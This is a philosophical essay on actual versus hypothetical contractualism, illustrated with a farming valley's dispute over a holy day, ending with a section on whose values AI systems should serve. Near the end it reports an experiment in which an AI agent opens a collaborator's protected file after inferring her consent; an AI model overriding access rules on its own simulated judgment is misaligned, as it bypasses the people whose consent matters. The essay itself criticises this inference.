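Porter reads Rawls as combining the actual and modal approaches, and on D'Agostino's account Rawls has an answer to this. People first agree to let surrogates represent them, as someone might appoint a trustee, and the surrogates then agree to the principles. But Southwood, himself a modal contractualist, points out that nobody has authorised an ideal counterpart to make such decisions for her. If the authorisation is only hypothetical, Edith can still ask what it has to do with her. If it must be actual, it has to meet strict conditions of its own,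 and it is unrealistic to expect everyone's authorisation to meet them.

A theorist can also design the surrogate to get the answer he wants. D'Agostino reports Bruce Ackerman's argument that every contract theory must specify who is choosing, in what situation, and from which options. An ideal Edith who cares most about her soul may choose the holy day, while one who cares most about independence will choose to plough. If the theorist removes everything that could bias her, she has no basis for choosing. Rawls replied that his specification uses assumptions that people in his society share. That reply won't work in the valley, because the households disagree about the assumptions that matter.

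### Rules made for better people

Idealised people may also choose rules that suit only themselves. A theory commits the conditional fallacy when it explains what something is like by what would happen in circumstances that would change the thing itself. Suikkanen gives the example of a shy chameleon that is green on its leaf but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. If being red means that it would look red to an observer, the chameleon is red even when it is alone and green.

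Suikkanen argues that Southwood's theory makes this mistake. On that theory, an act is wrong if people would agree to live by a code forbidding it, supposing they were all perfect at deliberating together. Such people would be open, sincere and willing to change their minds. They would never settle disagreements by coercion, and they would all know this. Suikkanen concludes that they would have no reason to adopt a rule against coercion, since it would prevent nothing and give everyone one more rule to learn. The theory then fails to condemn real coercion, including what the eighty might do to Edith.

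Southwood replies that the rule might help to keep perfect deliberators from changing, and that a rule can express what people value even if nobody is tempted to break it. Suikkanen doubts that we could know what these people would want to express without reading our own values into them. But Southwood admits that the problem also has a simpler form. Perfect deliberators would presumably agree to settle their conflicts by long discussions that included everyone. If the stream is rising and somebody has to decide about the sluice within the hour, real farmers who tried to follow that rule would let the lower fields flood.

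Southwood's solution adapts an idea from the philosopher Michael Smith. Alma is such a bad loser at squash that if she tries to shake hands with an opponent who has beaten her, she will punch her. A fully rational Alma would shake hands herself, but she would want the real Alma to go away and cool off. On Southwood's "advice model", ideal contractors likewise choose rules suited to people as they are. They can't decide how somebody else will live, so they make conditional decisions, like deciding to take a painkiller if one drinks too much on Saturday. They agree to live by certain principles insofar as they have our characteristics and are in our circumstances. For the sluice, they might agree that whoever is nearest the gate should decide.

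This might make morality too easy. Suppose affluent people ought to give *n* per cent of their income to those in dire need, and almost nobody does. Contractors who imagined themselves in our place might agree to a smaller figure, because they would know that people wouldn't give *n* per cent. Southwood answers that people who don't give that much now might do so if they had agreed to the principle and made it their own. The contractors should ask for less only if people are unable to give *n* per cent, in which case people have no duty to give that much.

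The advice model seems to correct the theory's verdicts, but it does not answer D'Agostino's objection, because the person who makes the conditional decision is still not Edith.

Suikkanen finds a related problem in the standard version of Scanlon's theory, which compares worlds where everyone has adopted a given moral code. Nobody in those worlds needs moral improvement, so the theory can't explain why Rick, a liar and thief who wants to be better, ought to take a course in virtue. Suikkanen proposes that each code include rules about how to teach it, and that we compare codes at whatever level of acceptance the teaching would produce. More teaching generally means less killing, stealing and cheating, but eventually it interferes with freedom of conscience and speech. He concludes that some people would not accept the code that nobody could reasonably reject. On this version, modal contractualists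 should always expect dissenters, and they have reasons of their own not to try too hard to convert them.

### Borman's defence of actual agreement

Borman (2015), in *Actual Agreement Contractualism*, argues that norms arise from actual attempts to reach legitimate terms of cooperation among everyone affected. In Nipissing University's *About Me* (2012), he describes his project as a contractualism centred on pursuing actual agreement in specific, non-ideal conditions. He defends it, particularly against Scanlon's objections, and argues that it resolves problems internal to the hypothetical approach. He also finds it attractive for what it implies about the purpose of moral theory and the obligation to justify our actions to others.

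That obligation is a good starting point for challenging Scanlon, who also puts justifiability to others at the centre of morality. If the eighty owe Edith a justification, it seems odd that they could provide it without speaking to her, by working out at home what she could reasonably reject. In *First-Personal Moral Testimony* (2020), Borman argues that first-personal testimony is part of what makes moral norms legitimate, not merely information for others to use in private deliberation.

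Scanlon could reply that the eighty should ask Edith because she knows best how the ban would affect her. But this treats her answer as evidence, and people sometimes have enough evidence already. A man who has been married for forty years may know exactly what his wife would say about taking in a lodger, but he still wrongs her if he lets the room without asking.

Borman's formula also gives a say to people whom Porter's definition leaves out. A rule about the sluice may bind only the 100 households, but it affects farms further downstream, so the households would have to seek terms with them too. The formula also suggests an answer to Southwood because it refers to attempts, and real people can try to include everyone, share what they know and listen to one another, even if they never do so perfectly.

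Suppose the households meet every week through the winter to seek agreement, and Edith hears all the arguments and still rejects the ban. If a norm requires agreement, there is no norm, and the farmer who held out over the sluice regains his veto. If an honest attempt to agree is enough, the eighty may bind Edith to a rule she has rejected, and the theory is no longer actual contractualism in Porter's sense. An actual contractualist therefore has to require agreement and accept that some matters will stay unsettled, which is tolerable for ploughing but much less so for the sluice.

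### Who decides that a dissenter is unreasonable?

In Scanlon's theory, nobody decides whether Edith could reasonably reject the ban. It is a fact about reasons, and the eighty can be wrong about it. But people have to act on their own judgments of what is reasonable, and Scanlon admits that these judgments can be much less clear than the moral conclusions they are supposed to explain. He also allows that some claims about reasons may be neither true nor false. If the claim that Edith is unreasonable is one of these, the eighty can't justify the ban by saying that they have discovered a fact she missed.

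The eighty impose on Edith when they rely on their judgment that she is unreasonable to fine her, give her orders or blame her. Merely thinking her unreasonable is not an imposition, and she may think the same of them. Borman (2024), in *Validity, Standing, Community*, sketches a common view that makes the step from judgment to sanction look easy. Because valid moral norms bind everyone, everyone has at least some standing to sanction a person who breaks one. On this view, the eighty need only be right about the norm. But they are parties to the dispute, and Locke's warning about people who judge their own cases applies here as much as it does to punishing thieves.

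An arbitrator helps only if Edith agrees to one, since otherwise someone also has to decide whether refusing an arbitrator is reasonable. A modal contractualist can say that at some point a refusal is unreasonable, whether or not the dissenter admits it. That may be true, but anyone who uses force on that basis is still imposing a judgment that Edith rejects.

Actual contractualists also need judges to decide whether the Ashes' silence was consent, whether the farmhand agreed freely, and whether the farmer who wants 295 days' labour is bluffing. But these are mostly questions about what people did and thought, and the person concerned is often the best witness. Edith's opinion that her refusal is reasonable does very little to settle whether it is.

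Mistakes under the two tests can also affect different people. If the eighty wrongly conclude that Edith has not accepted the ban, she ploughs a field she should have left alone. If they wrongly conclude that she could not reasonably reject it, she may lose her hay. But suppose Edith employs farmhands and rejects a rule that gives them a day off. Then leaving her alone may be the worse mistake, because the farmhands lose their day off. So there is a strong case for requiring Edith's own acceptance before anyone tells her when she may plough by herself. When she wants to keep her farmhands at work all week, it makes more sense to ask whether her refusal is reasonable, and to have someone other than the eighty decide.

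## Shared rules that each person accepts on grounds of their own

Edith can plough alone without much harm to anyone, but the households can hardly do without some rule about the sluice. They might avoid imposing on one another by revising the rule until each household has its own grounds for accepting it. Rawls and Gaus both take this approach, though they disagree about how much of those grounds people need to share.

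### Porter's hybrid contractualism

Porter reads Rawls as a hybrid contractualist who uses modal reasons to justify a test of actual acceptance. Such a theorist might argue that everyone has strong reason to want control over which institutions they must obey, so nobody could reasonably reject a principle that gives institutions authority over a person only if that person accepts them. The theorist then applies this principle by looking at what real people accept. Edith's refusal therefore counts under a principle that the eighty could not reasonably reject.

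This helps answer the complaint that the individualistic ideal fails its own test, since the hybrid test doesn't depend on the devout farmer accepting it. But the reasons that support the test may also limit it, because the lower farms could reasonably reject a principle that lets one household block every rule about the sluice. A hybrid theorist may therefore have to deny that this household's refusal is decisive.

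Porter presents Rawls's argument for his egalitarian theory, "justice as fairness", as a detailed attempt to show that each person actually accepts the theory in the relevant sense. Porter thinks the attempt succeeds, and in a more unified way than left-libertarianism, which also tries to combine actual contractualism with equality. Presumably citizens accept the theory much as the Dales accept the holy day, by holding other beliefs that support it. Acceptance can hardly mean that they would all vote for it, since plenty of them oppose redistribution.

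### Principles built from familiar ideas

Rawls calls his method political constructivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) compares it to how drivers think about speed limits. Many believe that a local limit gives them a reason to slow down because of who set it, and not only because the speed is sensible. Similarly, a constructivist holds that a principle of justice can be sound because the right procedure produces it. In Rawls's theory, that procedure is the original position, an imaginary meeting where representatives choose principles without knowing anything particular about the people they represent.

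Rawls designs the procedure from ideas that he takes as given rather than constructs, mainly that society is a fair system of cooperation and that its citizens are free and equal. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) says these ideas are latent in the public culture of a constitutional democracy, including its main institutions and the accepted ways of interpreting them. He argues that because people justify institutions to those who disagree with them, they have to start from premises that both sides recognise.

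Porter places this method in Locke's tradition of actual contractualism. No citizen has ever been in the original position, but she may accept the ideas that Rawls used to design it, and then its result is more than a stranger's choice. Wong (2017), in *Is Rawls Really a Kantian Contractarian?*, describes another way to bring the contract closer to real people. Samuel Freeman locates it in the public agreement of citizens in a well-ordered society, who know who they are and what they believe. But a well-ordered society is itself an ideal, so this agreement is hypothetical too. (Wong also calls Rawls's theory a hybrid, but he means that its contractors reason both about their own good and about what they can justify to others.)

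In the valley, the households might all think that whoever sows a field should reap it, and that every household may speak at the meeting. A constructivist could work from these ideas to a rule that lets each household decide about work on its own land. The devout farmer will object that this leaves out the most important fact, that the day is holy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, Rawls answers that a modern society cannot simultaneously protect civil liberties, unite its citizens around shared political values and govern by the whole truth, because free people will go on disagreeing about the whole truth. He puts liberty first, and hopes that unity will usually matter more than anything citizens could gain by acting on the whole truth.

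### Overlapping consensus

Citizens may accept the same political principles for quite different reasons. Rawls gives a model case with three citizens. One belongs to a religion whose account of faith leads to toleration. Another holds a liberal philosophy of life like Kant's or John Stuart Mill's. The third has no wider doctrine, and thinks that the political values normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that people can derive from different premises, and calls this agreement an overlapping consensus.

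Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, which resembles a treaty between two states that would each break it if circumstances changed. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. If they tolerated each other, they did so only while neither side was strong enough to repress the other. Rawls's test for an overlapping consensus is whether each group would keep supporting the principles if its own view became dominant.

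Suppose the valley adopts the rule that each household decides about its own land. One devout household supports it because it thinks forced worship is worthless. Another wants to confiscate ploughs, but holds back because it needs its neighbours' help at harvest. Both may have accepted the rule if acceptance means consent, which need not be sincere, but only the first has if acceptance means endorsement. The difference matters to the twenty because the second household could stop holding back if a new threshing machine meant it no longer needed their help.

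### Citizens whom Rawls calls unreasonable

That second household would not belong to an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) holds that a reasonable doctrine must accept constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. A devout person can hold such a doctrine. In a 1998 letter, Rawls says that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, can support a constitutional democracy even though they rest on the authority of a church or a sacred text. But he says political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth.

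The law still applies to those people. Rawls says that the principles of justice, and the actions they permit, determine how far a society tolerates unreasonable doctrines. Elsewhere in the book he writes of containing doctrines that reject democratic freedoms, as one contains war and disease. A household that wants to confiscate ploughs can therefore keep its opinions, but the law imposes the decision against confiscation on it, whether or not it accepts the principles behind that decision. There may be a good case for this imposition.

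Porter's reading could accommodate such a household if the household accepts more than it admits. It speaks at the meeting and expects others to respect its fences, so it may already be committed to the equal standing it denies its neighbours. That seems plausible for many unreasonable citizens, but someone could sincerely believe that only the observant should have a vote. A hybrid theorist would then have to say that this person's refusal doesn't count because the modal reasons for the test don't extend to it, which makes the theory simply modal contractualism in this person's case.

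Rawls does not expect unanimity. He lists it as a general fact about democracies that a stable one needs the free support of a substantial majority of its politically active citizens. A regime with that support could still impose its laws on many people.

### Gaus's eligible rules

Gaus requires less agreement on premises than Rawls, but under his test every person must have reason to prefer each particular rule to having no rule. Having no rule means nobody can demand anything of anybody on the matter. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *The Order of Public Reason*, Gaus argues that if a rule fails this test, some people are using the idea of morality to rule other people's lives.

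Suppose three farmers need a rule about the sluice gate on the holy day. They consider three rules and the option of having none:

- X: someone sets the gate the evening before, and nobody touches it until the day is over
- Y: households that do not keep the holy day look after the gate
- Z: all households take turns at the gate, including on the holy day
- N: there is no shared rule, and anyone may move the gate

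Ann keeps the holy day and would rather have no rule than one that makes her work on it. Ben does not keep it and wants somebody to watch the gate because his fields flood easily. Cy cares most about sharing the work equally, so he likes Z best and dislikes leaving the work to a few households.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | X | Y | N | Z |
| **Ben** | Y | X | Z | N |
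| **Cy** | Z | X | Y | N |

A rule is eligible if everyone ranks it above having no rule (N). X and Y are eligible, but Z is not, because Ann would rather have no rule than Z. Gaus then removes any eligible rule that everyone ranks below another eligible rule. He can remove neither X nor Y, since Ann and Cy prefer X while Ben prefers Y.

Di lives on the hill, has her own spring and ranks N first. If she joins the group, no rule is eligible any more, however she ranks the other three options and however badly her neighbours need a rule. Adding a person can never make an ineligible rule eligible, because it only adds one more ranking that every rule must satisfy.

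### From two eligible rules to one

Without Di, the farmers still have to choose between X and Y. If they voted, X would win by two to one. Ben might prefer to toss a coin, which would give Y an even chance. Their disagreement about the rule has become a disagreement about how to choose it, and Gaus thinks this will happen with any procedure they consider.

His solution is that people can converge on one rule without first justifying a procedure. Suppose that 50 of the valley's households prefer X, like Ann, and 50 prefer Y, like Ben. A household gains more from following a rule when more of its neighbours follow it, and its gain is 50% higher if it prefers that rule. If *s* is the share of households following X, a household like Ben's gets 2*s* from following X and 3(1 − *s*) from following Y, so it does better with X once *s* is above 0.6. Likewise, a household like Ann's does better with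 Y once *s* is below 0.4. If every household follows the rule it prefers, *s* is 0.5 and nobody has a reason to switch. But if eleven of Ben's allies give up on Y after a summer when the gatekeepers were ill, 61 households follow X, and the other 39 do better by joining them.

Gaus holds that X then becomes the uniquely justified rule, although it was no better than Y from an impartial point of view. Ann may insist that Ben leave the gate alone, and Ben has reason by his own standards to comply. Ben's obligation depends partly on what other people actually do, as it does with Scanlon's established practices. But Gaus also requires that Ben have reason to prefer the practice to having none.

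Matthew Lister (2011), reviewing Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason*, asks why the same argument could not justify a method of voting. If the valley had drifted into settling such matters by majority vote, and everyone preferred this to having no method, the method would seem as well justified as X. This is a good objection to Gaus's reluctance to rely on votes. It does not show that every result would be acceptable, so the farmers might sensibly vote only on rules that are already eligible. Ganghof considers a legislative procedure of this kind in *Does public reason require super-majoritarian democracy?* Gaus thinks only some sort of democracy can justifiably turn abstract rights into law.

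### How much to correct people's rankings

Gaus uses the rankings of "Members of the Public" rather than those real people would give if asked. These Members are moderately idealised versions of real people, who reason well from their real counterparts' values. Suppose Di ranks N first because she thinks her spring will never run dry. In fact the stream feeds the spring, and careless use of the gate would empty it by August. If a better-informed Di would rank X and Y above N, both rules become eligible again.

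The real Di has still not accepted anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gaus rejects what he calls "justificatory populism", the view that everyone must actually assent. But correcting people too much brings back the problem with Southwood's perfect deliberators, whose rules may not suit real people. For instance, if perfectly rational beings had no religion, they would not care about religious freedom, and their choices would be of little use to Ann.

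Correcting Di's mistake about the spring does not change her values, and she would probably thank her neighbours for telling her. But perhaps she knows the facts about the spring and would still rather risk a dry August than be bound by a rule. To make X eligible, a theorist would then have to correct her love of independence, and her idealised ranking would reflect the theorist's values more than hers. Gaus's method is modal contractualism in both cases, but in the first it stays close to what Di would actually accept.

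Gaus also excludes some rules before anyone ranks them. A rule must not seriously threaten anyone's basic good, such as her bodily integrity or her control over the main decisions in her life, and those who propose it must be willing to accept it if they changed places. Kugelberg and Kugelberg (2022), in *Public justification, gender, and the family*, point out that people will disagree about these conditions too. James Mill sincerely thought that women did not need the vote because their husbands and fathers would look after their interests, while his son John Stuart Mill thought this arrangement oppressive. Gaus sides with the son, but the Kugelbergs argue that to do so he needs a standard of his own that goes beyond what each person's values support.

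An actual contractualist could still use Gaus's method to find rules worth proposing. She would then show Di where her water comes from and ask her to accept the rule. If Di still refused, Gaus might say that Di had reason to comply, but the actual contractualist would have to say that the rule did not bind her.

### Shared reasons and different reasons

Shadd distinguishes "consensus" theories, which require people to support coercion for similar public reasons, from "convergence" theories, which require only that each person have some reason to support it, even a religious one. Gaus's theory is a convergence theory, as is Hobbes's on Nagel's reading. Rawls combines the two, since his citizens support the political principles from within their different doctrines but argue about fundamental political questions in terms they share.

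Shared reasons are most useful when an unforeseen case comes up. Suppose all the households accept a rule that farmhands have the holy day off. The observant accept it as worship, the Dales because farmhands need rest, and Edith because she thinks nobody should have to work on a day that matters to them. Then a farmhand offers to work that day for double pay. Edith would let him, the observant would not, and the Dales would want to know how tired he is. They respond differently because they agreed on the rule but not on its purpose. Rawls recognizes this danger and says that agreement on a conception of justice is worthless without agreement on how to apply it and what counts as evidence.

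But requiring shared reasons would leave the valley with fewer rules. The observant household might have no interest in a day off as such, and Edith has no interest in worship, yet both would be glad of this rule. It would also be odd to discount the observant household's acceptance because its reason is religious, since the aim was to find a rule each household could accept from its own point of view. The households could keep the rule and add a procedure for hard cases, since a procedure is easier to agree on than a common purpose.

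Sudarshan (2020), in *Disagreement, Concepts and Convergence*, argues that neither kind of political liberalism can produce a stable order when reasonable people disagree about justice itself. Under his alternative, people have sufficient moral reason to accept a principle in their particular circumstances while still campaigning for the one they think ideal. Ben could then follow X while arguing for Y at every meeting. He wouldn't have to believe that X is right, but he would have a moral reason to comply even when he could get away with moving the gate.

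### Muldoon's continuing bargains

Ryan Muldoon goes further in *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, which Southwood discusses at length in *Contractualism and radical pluralism*. Muldoon wants a contract that includes illiberal and unreasonable people as well as liberal ones. He thinks theorists in the Kantian tradition face a dilemma. If their contractors are as diverse as real people, they will agree on very little. If the theorists remove the deepest disagreements first, the contractors will choose liberal principles that real dissenters won't abide by.

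Muldoon proposes that people strike actual bargains that benefit each side, with almost no restrictions on what they bring to the bargaining, and renegotiate them over time. They also learn from experiments in living. In the valley, the eighty might offer Edith two days' help with her harvest each year if she stops ploughing on the holy day. If she agrees, she has accepted the restriction without changing her mind about the day, and the observant farmers get the quiet they wanted. This is an attractive solution for an actual contractualist.

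Southwood doubts that Muldoon's contract can work for a whole society. As with morality, he can't see how an actual agreement could include everyone, and he suspects that the contract is really hypothetical. He also points out that Muldoon's best examples are economic. Southwood might buy good cheese from a supporter of the French far-right politician Marine Le Pen, but he would not bargain with her about immigration policy. Similarly, Edith may sell a day's ploughing but refuse to bargain over her children's education.

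Southwood also worries about the terms of the bargains. Muldoon puts no limit on using unjustly gained advantages, so someone who accepts a bad bargain out of weakness will look for chances to break it. If everything is open to renegotiation, nobody can safely plan for the long term. And because people bargain from their existing attitudes, they are likely to make concessions to prejudice and stupidity, which Southwood calls the concessional fallacy.

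The last objection is strong if the bargains are supposed to determine what justice is. It has less force against someone who thinks only that people are not bound until they agree, since she can still call a bargain unjust on other grounds, as Locke could. The objection about weakness still applies to her view. If the eighty own the only mill, they can get Edith's agreement for much less than two days' help.

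Southwood also questions whether people need to agree as much as Muldoon supposes. For example, he and a friend used to go to the cinema together, although they had fundamentally different ideas about what films are for. They hardly ever agreed about which film they ought to see, but they always managed to choose one.

### What a shared rule may rest on

Rawls and Gaus both imply that a shared rule may match one group's values as long as the others accept it on grounds of their own. The farmhands' day off falls on the eighty's holy day, and the eighty would have chosen it anyway, but it is not an imposition on Edith because she has her own reason for wanting it. She could fairly object if her neighbours had invented that reason for her, or if the only argument for the rule were that God commands it. Only the eighty's values support the ban on ploughing, because Edith does not share their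 reason for it and her own values give her no other.

A rule can also make room for different values by dividing authority. Gaus thinks modern societies made a great moral discovery in what he calls jurisdictional rights, such as private property and privacy, which give each person a sphere where she can decide what happens by her own standards. Ann and Edith can then each plough their own fields as they see fit, but this approach doesn't work for the gate.

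Eligible rules also do not treat everyone's values equally. If 80 of the 100 households think like Ann, they will start out following X, and the other 20 will do better to join them. The majority thus gets its first choice without a vote. Ben accepts X for the sake of his fields, so the rule does not rest on Ann's religion, but he gets only his second choice because more households think like her.

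### Too few rules, or too many old ones

Critics have accused Gaus of leaving people with hardly any rules. The Kugelbergs give the example of a law granting a month's paid parental leave, which Gaus's method excludes if one citizen would rather have no law. They report Andrew Lister's objection that the most libertarian citizen would always get her way, and David Enoch's objection that the only possible outcome is anarchy. Gaus accepts part of the charge. The subtitle of Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, refers to a "classical tilt" towards limited government, and in his *Précis* he says that political philosophers need not justify everything that present states do.

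Andrew Lister (2011) adds that reasonable people will disagree about which laws are eligible, even if they all accept Gaus's method. They may dispute whether Di's objection survives idealisation, or whether parental leave should count as a separate law or as part of a larger package that she prefers to nothing.

The Kugelbergs' own objection is that Gaus's theory makes too many established customs binding. Betty and Alf are expecting a baby in a society where women do most of the care and men most of the earning. Betty would like to share both equally. But if there were no rule about care, Alf would owe her no help, and nobody would owe her anything when she was ill or old. So she ranks the existing custom above having no rule. Some people like the custom best, so no alternative beats it in everyone's ranking. Since people also follow it, Gaus's theory makes it binding and implies that Betty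 does wrong if she insists on an equal share.

Suppose, for example, that a wet year makes N so dangerous that Ann now ranks it last, below Z. Her opinion of working on the holy day hasn't improved, but Z is now eligible. If most of her neighbours already take turns at the gate, she must take hers. Both charges therefore have the same source. Someone who can manage comfortably without a rule, as Di can, may block every rule, but if nobody can, almost any rule will pass.

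Gaus replies that people who gain most from a rule need not give up their extra gains, just as a shopper who would have paid more need not do so. He also thinks it is good that people come to embrace rules they once disliked, since this makes morality stable. The Kugelbergs think this change of heart should make us suspicious, because women who grow up with an unequal custom may learn to prefer it. The comparison with shopping is also weak, since a shopper can usually try another shop, while Betty's alternative is a society in which nobody owes anyone care.

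The method would be hard to repair by letting people reject any rule to which they prefer an alternative. Ben could then reject X because he prefers Y, and Ann could reject Y because she prefers X, so there would be no rule for the gate. Perhaps Betty should comply for now and campaign for something better, as Sudarshan's view would allow. An actual contractualist would go further and say that the custom does not bind Betty if she rejects it, even if she would be worse off with no custom at all. But Alf may then say that he never accepted an equal split, and the baby will still need care while they argue.

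## Whose values an AI system used by many people may serve

Nobody designed the custom that Betty dislikes, and her neighbours might need years to change it. A company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system can change how it behaves for all its users at once, in an afternoon. The system's answers to questions about abortion, religion or bringing up children will suit some moral conceptions better than others, and few users will have had any say in what it answers.

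AI researchers call the task of making systems act on human values "alignment". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical part, how to get values into a system, and a normative part, which values to put there. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts that engineers can finish the technical part before choosing the values. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. This fits utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise overall welfare, better than it fits a theory of rights, in which some acts are wrong however much good they would do. So a choice of training method may already favour one side of a moral disagreement.

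### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their different beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if developers found that theory, they could not expect to persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel considers three ways to find principles that people can accept as fair.

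One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, in Rawls's sense, that already exists around the world. Human rights are the obvious candidate, since people support them for many different religious and philosophical reasons. But rights against violence have much wider support than rights to goods such as health care. Codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these words meant different things in different codes, and hardly any of the codes came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

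Another way is to ask what people would choose in Rawls's original position, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides even their moral beliefs from them. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. This agreement is hypothetical, but *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five experiments that brought it closer to real life. The 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group more often told the assistant to put the worst-off first. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after they learned their position and knew what they were accepting. But the veil in these experiments did not hide participants' moral beliefs, so we can learn little from the result about a dispute like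 the one over the holy day.

The third way is for people to discuss the principles and vote on them. Gabriel thinks this can add legitimacy to justification, because people's active endorsement makes the principles binding in a way they otherwise would not be. Systems that make decisions at a national or international scale may need this endorsement, though less powerful systems may not.

Gabriel cites Simmons for this point, but Simmons's view is much stricter. If 80 per cent of a country voted for a set of AI principles, Simmons would say the vote did not bind the other 20 per cent, and perhaps not all of the 80 per cent either, since voting is usually not consent. Gabriel's proposal is closer to the majority-consent conception that Brighouse describes.

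### Fair processes and negotiated roles

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two popular views, that AI should be aligned with human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both views give too little guidance when several parties have a stake in what a system does, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's operation to the people it affects. They propose that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes.

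*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the parties as the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. A landlord might want help with a misleading letter to a tenant, for instance, and a developer might want the landlord to spend more time with the assistant than is good for him. The book suggests that such claims should be settled by principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse.

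A process can be fair to people who reject its result, but for an actual contractualist, the result binds them only if they accepted the process. So Gabriel and Keeling's account is a form of actual contractualism only if it requires each person to endorse the process or the principles.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask for something closer to actual agreement: AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and "all relevant stakeholders" should negotiate and agree on those norms. Developers commonly train a model by asking many people which of two answers is better and combining their judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers learn less about people's values from these judgments than they assume. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, even if they don't think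 it should.

The role they discuss most is the general-purpose assistant. They suggest that a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, and that it helps her make hard choices without pretending that one option is clearly best. It lets her values change without manipulating her, and it may refuse to help her harm others. Norms like these divide authority much as Gaus's jurisdictional rights do. One household could use an assistant to plan a day of worship, and Edith could use the same one to plan her ploughing.

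This would require the households to agree on only a little, but even that could be difficult, because the devout farmer may think a good assistant would never help anyone plough on the holy day. If "all relevant stakeholders" includes her, her refusal to agree might leave the assistant's role without a norm.

### Agreements that a machine works out

Real negotiations also take time, and an AI system may have only seconds. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, and spend more effort on this when the stakes are higher or the situation is unusual. They describe three sources for such an agreement. People can actually bargain, as in legislatures and citizens' assemblies, a system can simulate the bargain they would strike, or it can reuse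 the result of an earlier bargain, usually as a rule.

Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an arrangement *x* is by its Nash product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. Let Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) be what person *i* gains from *x* compared with no cooperation. The Nash product is the result of multiplying everyone's gains together:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

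Each method of finding an arrangement takes computing or time spent asking people. The system should choose the method with the highest expected Nash product after a deduction for these resources. A slow simulation is therefore worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the arrangement by more than the deduction.

They tried this on several language models with 120 easy cases and 120 hard ones. In one case, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody can reach. In the easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a bargain lead to the same answer. In the hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right but wrote the most text. Models told to pick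 a method first fell between the other two in both accuracy and length.

The researchers wrote the right answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can lead a model to the answers their theory recommends, but not whether the collaborator would have agreed. In the hard cases, the system infers her consent from the benefit she would receive. This resembles the case of Waldron's accident victim, whom nobody can ask. If the system can reach the collaborator, it should ask her. If she has already refused, it should give no weight to a simulation in which she agrees.

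Another of their examples doesn't have this problem. A town bans noise after ten at night, but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement would reasonably enforce the ban, but an AI system that did know could recommend an exception. The neighbours have actually agreed, and the system only makes their agreement easier to act on. If one neighbour hadn't agreed, the system would have to guess what she would say, and the case for the exception would be much weaker.

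Reusing old bargains can hide whether the parties actually agreed to them. Levine and colleagues suggest that a committee of people could accept or reject simulated bargains, and that developers could train models on the accepted ones. A rule learned this way would have the committee's actual acceptance but only simulated acceptance from everyone else. After training, a user could not distinguish it from a rule that the parties had negotiated themselves.

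### Adding gains and multiplying them

Levine and colleagues multiply people's gains together, but many alignment researchers would add them, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding. The theorem assumes that an AI system and all the people concerned have preferences that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, that the people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. If so, the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the argument partly because they think neither people nor AI systems have to satisfy those axioms.

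To see how the two rules differ, suppose two groups are choosing between three policies for an AI system. Each number is what a group would gain or lose compared with having no agreement.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | −1 | 9 | ruled out |
| P2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| P3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

P1 has the highest sum, but it leaves group B worse off than no agreement would. Group B therefore has no reason to accept P1, so P1 is not eligible in Gaus's terms. The product applies only to options that harm neither group, because two losses would multiply to a positive number. That leaves P2 and P3, and P3 has the higher product.

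This makes the product look like the natural rule for a contractualist, but neither group has agreed to use it. Group A prefers P2, which is also eligible, and may ask why it should accept a method that picks P3.

The product also depends on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose group A owns the computers that both groups rely on, and threatens to cut group B off if they can't agree. This makes group B's fallback worse by 3, so its gain from each policy rises by 3, although the policies haven't changed. The gains become (10, 2), (5, 6) and (4, 7), and the products 20, 30 and 28. P2, which is better for group A, now has the highest product, and even P1 has become eligible. A simulated bargain may therefore give a group the benefit of a threat it never actually made. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version of resource-rational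 contractualism that centres on impartial deliberation. That might keep such threats out, but it would take the agreement further from what the actual parties would accept.

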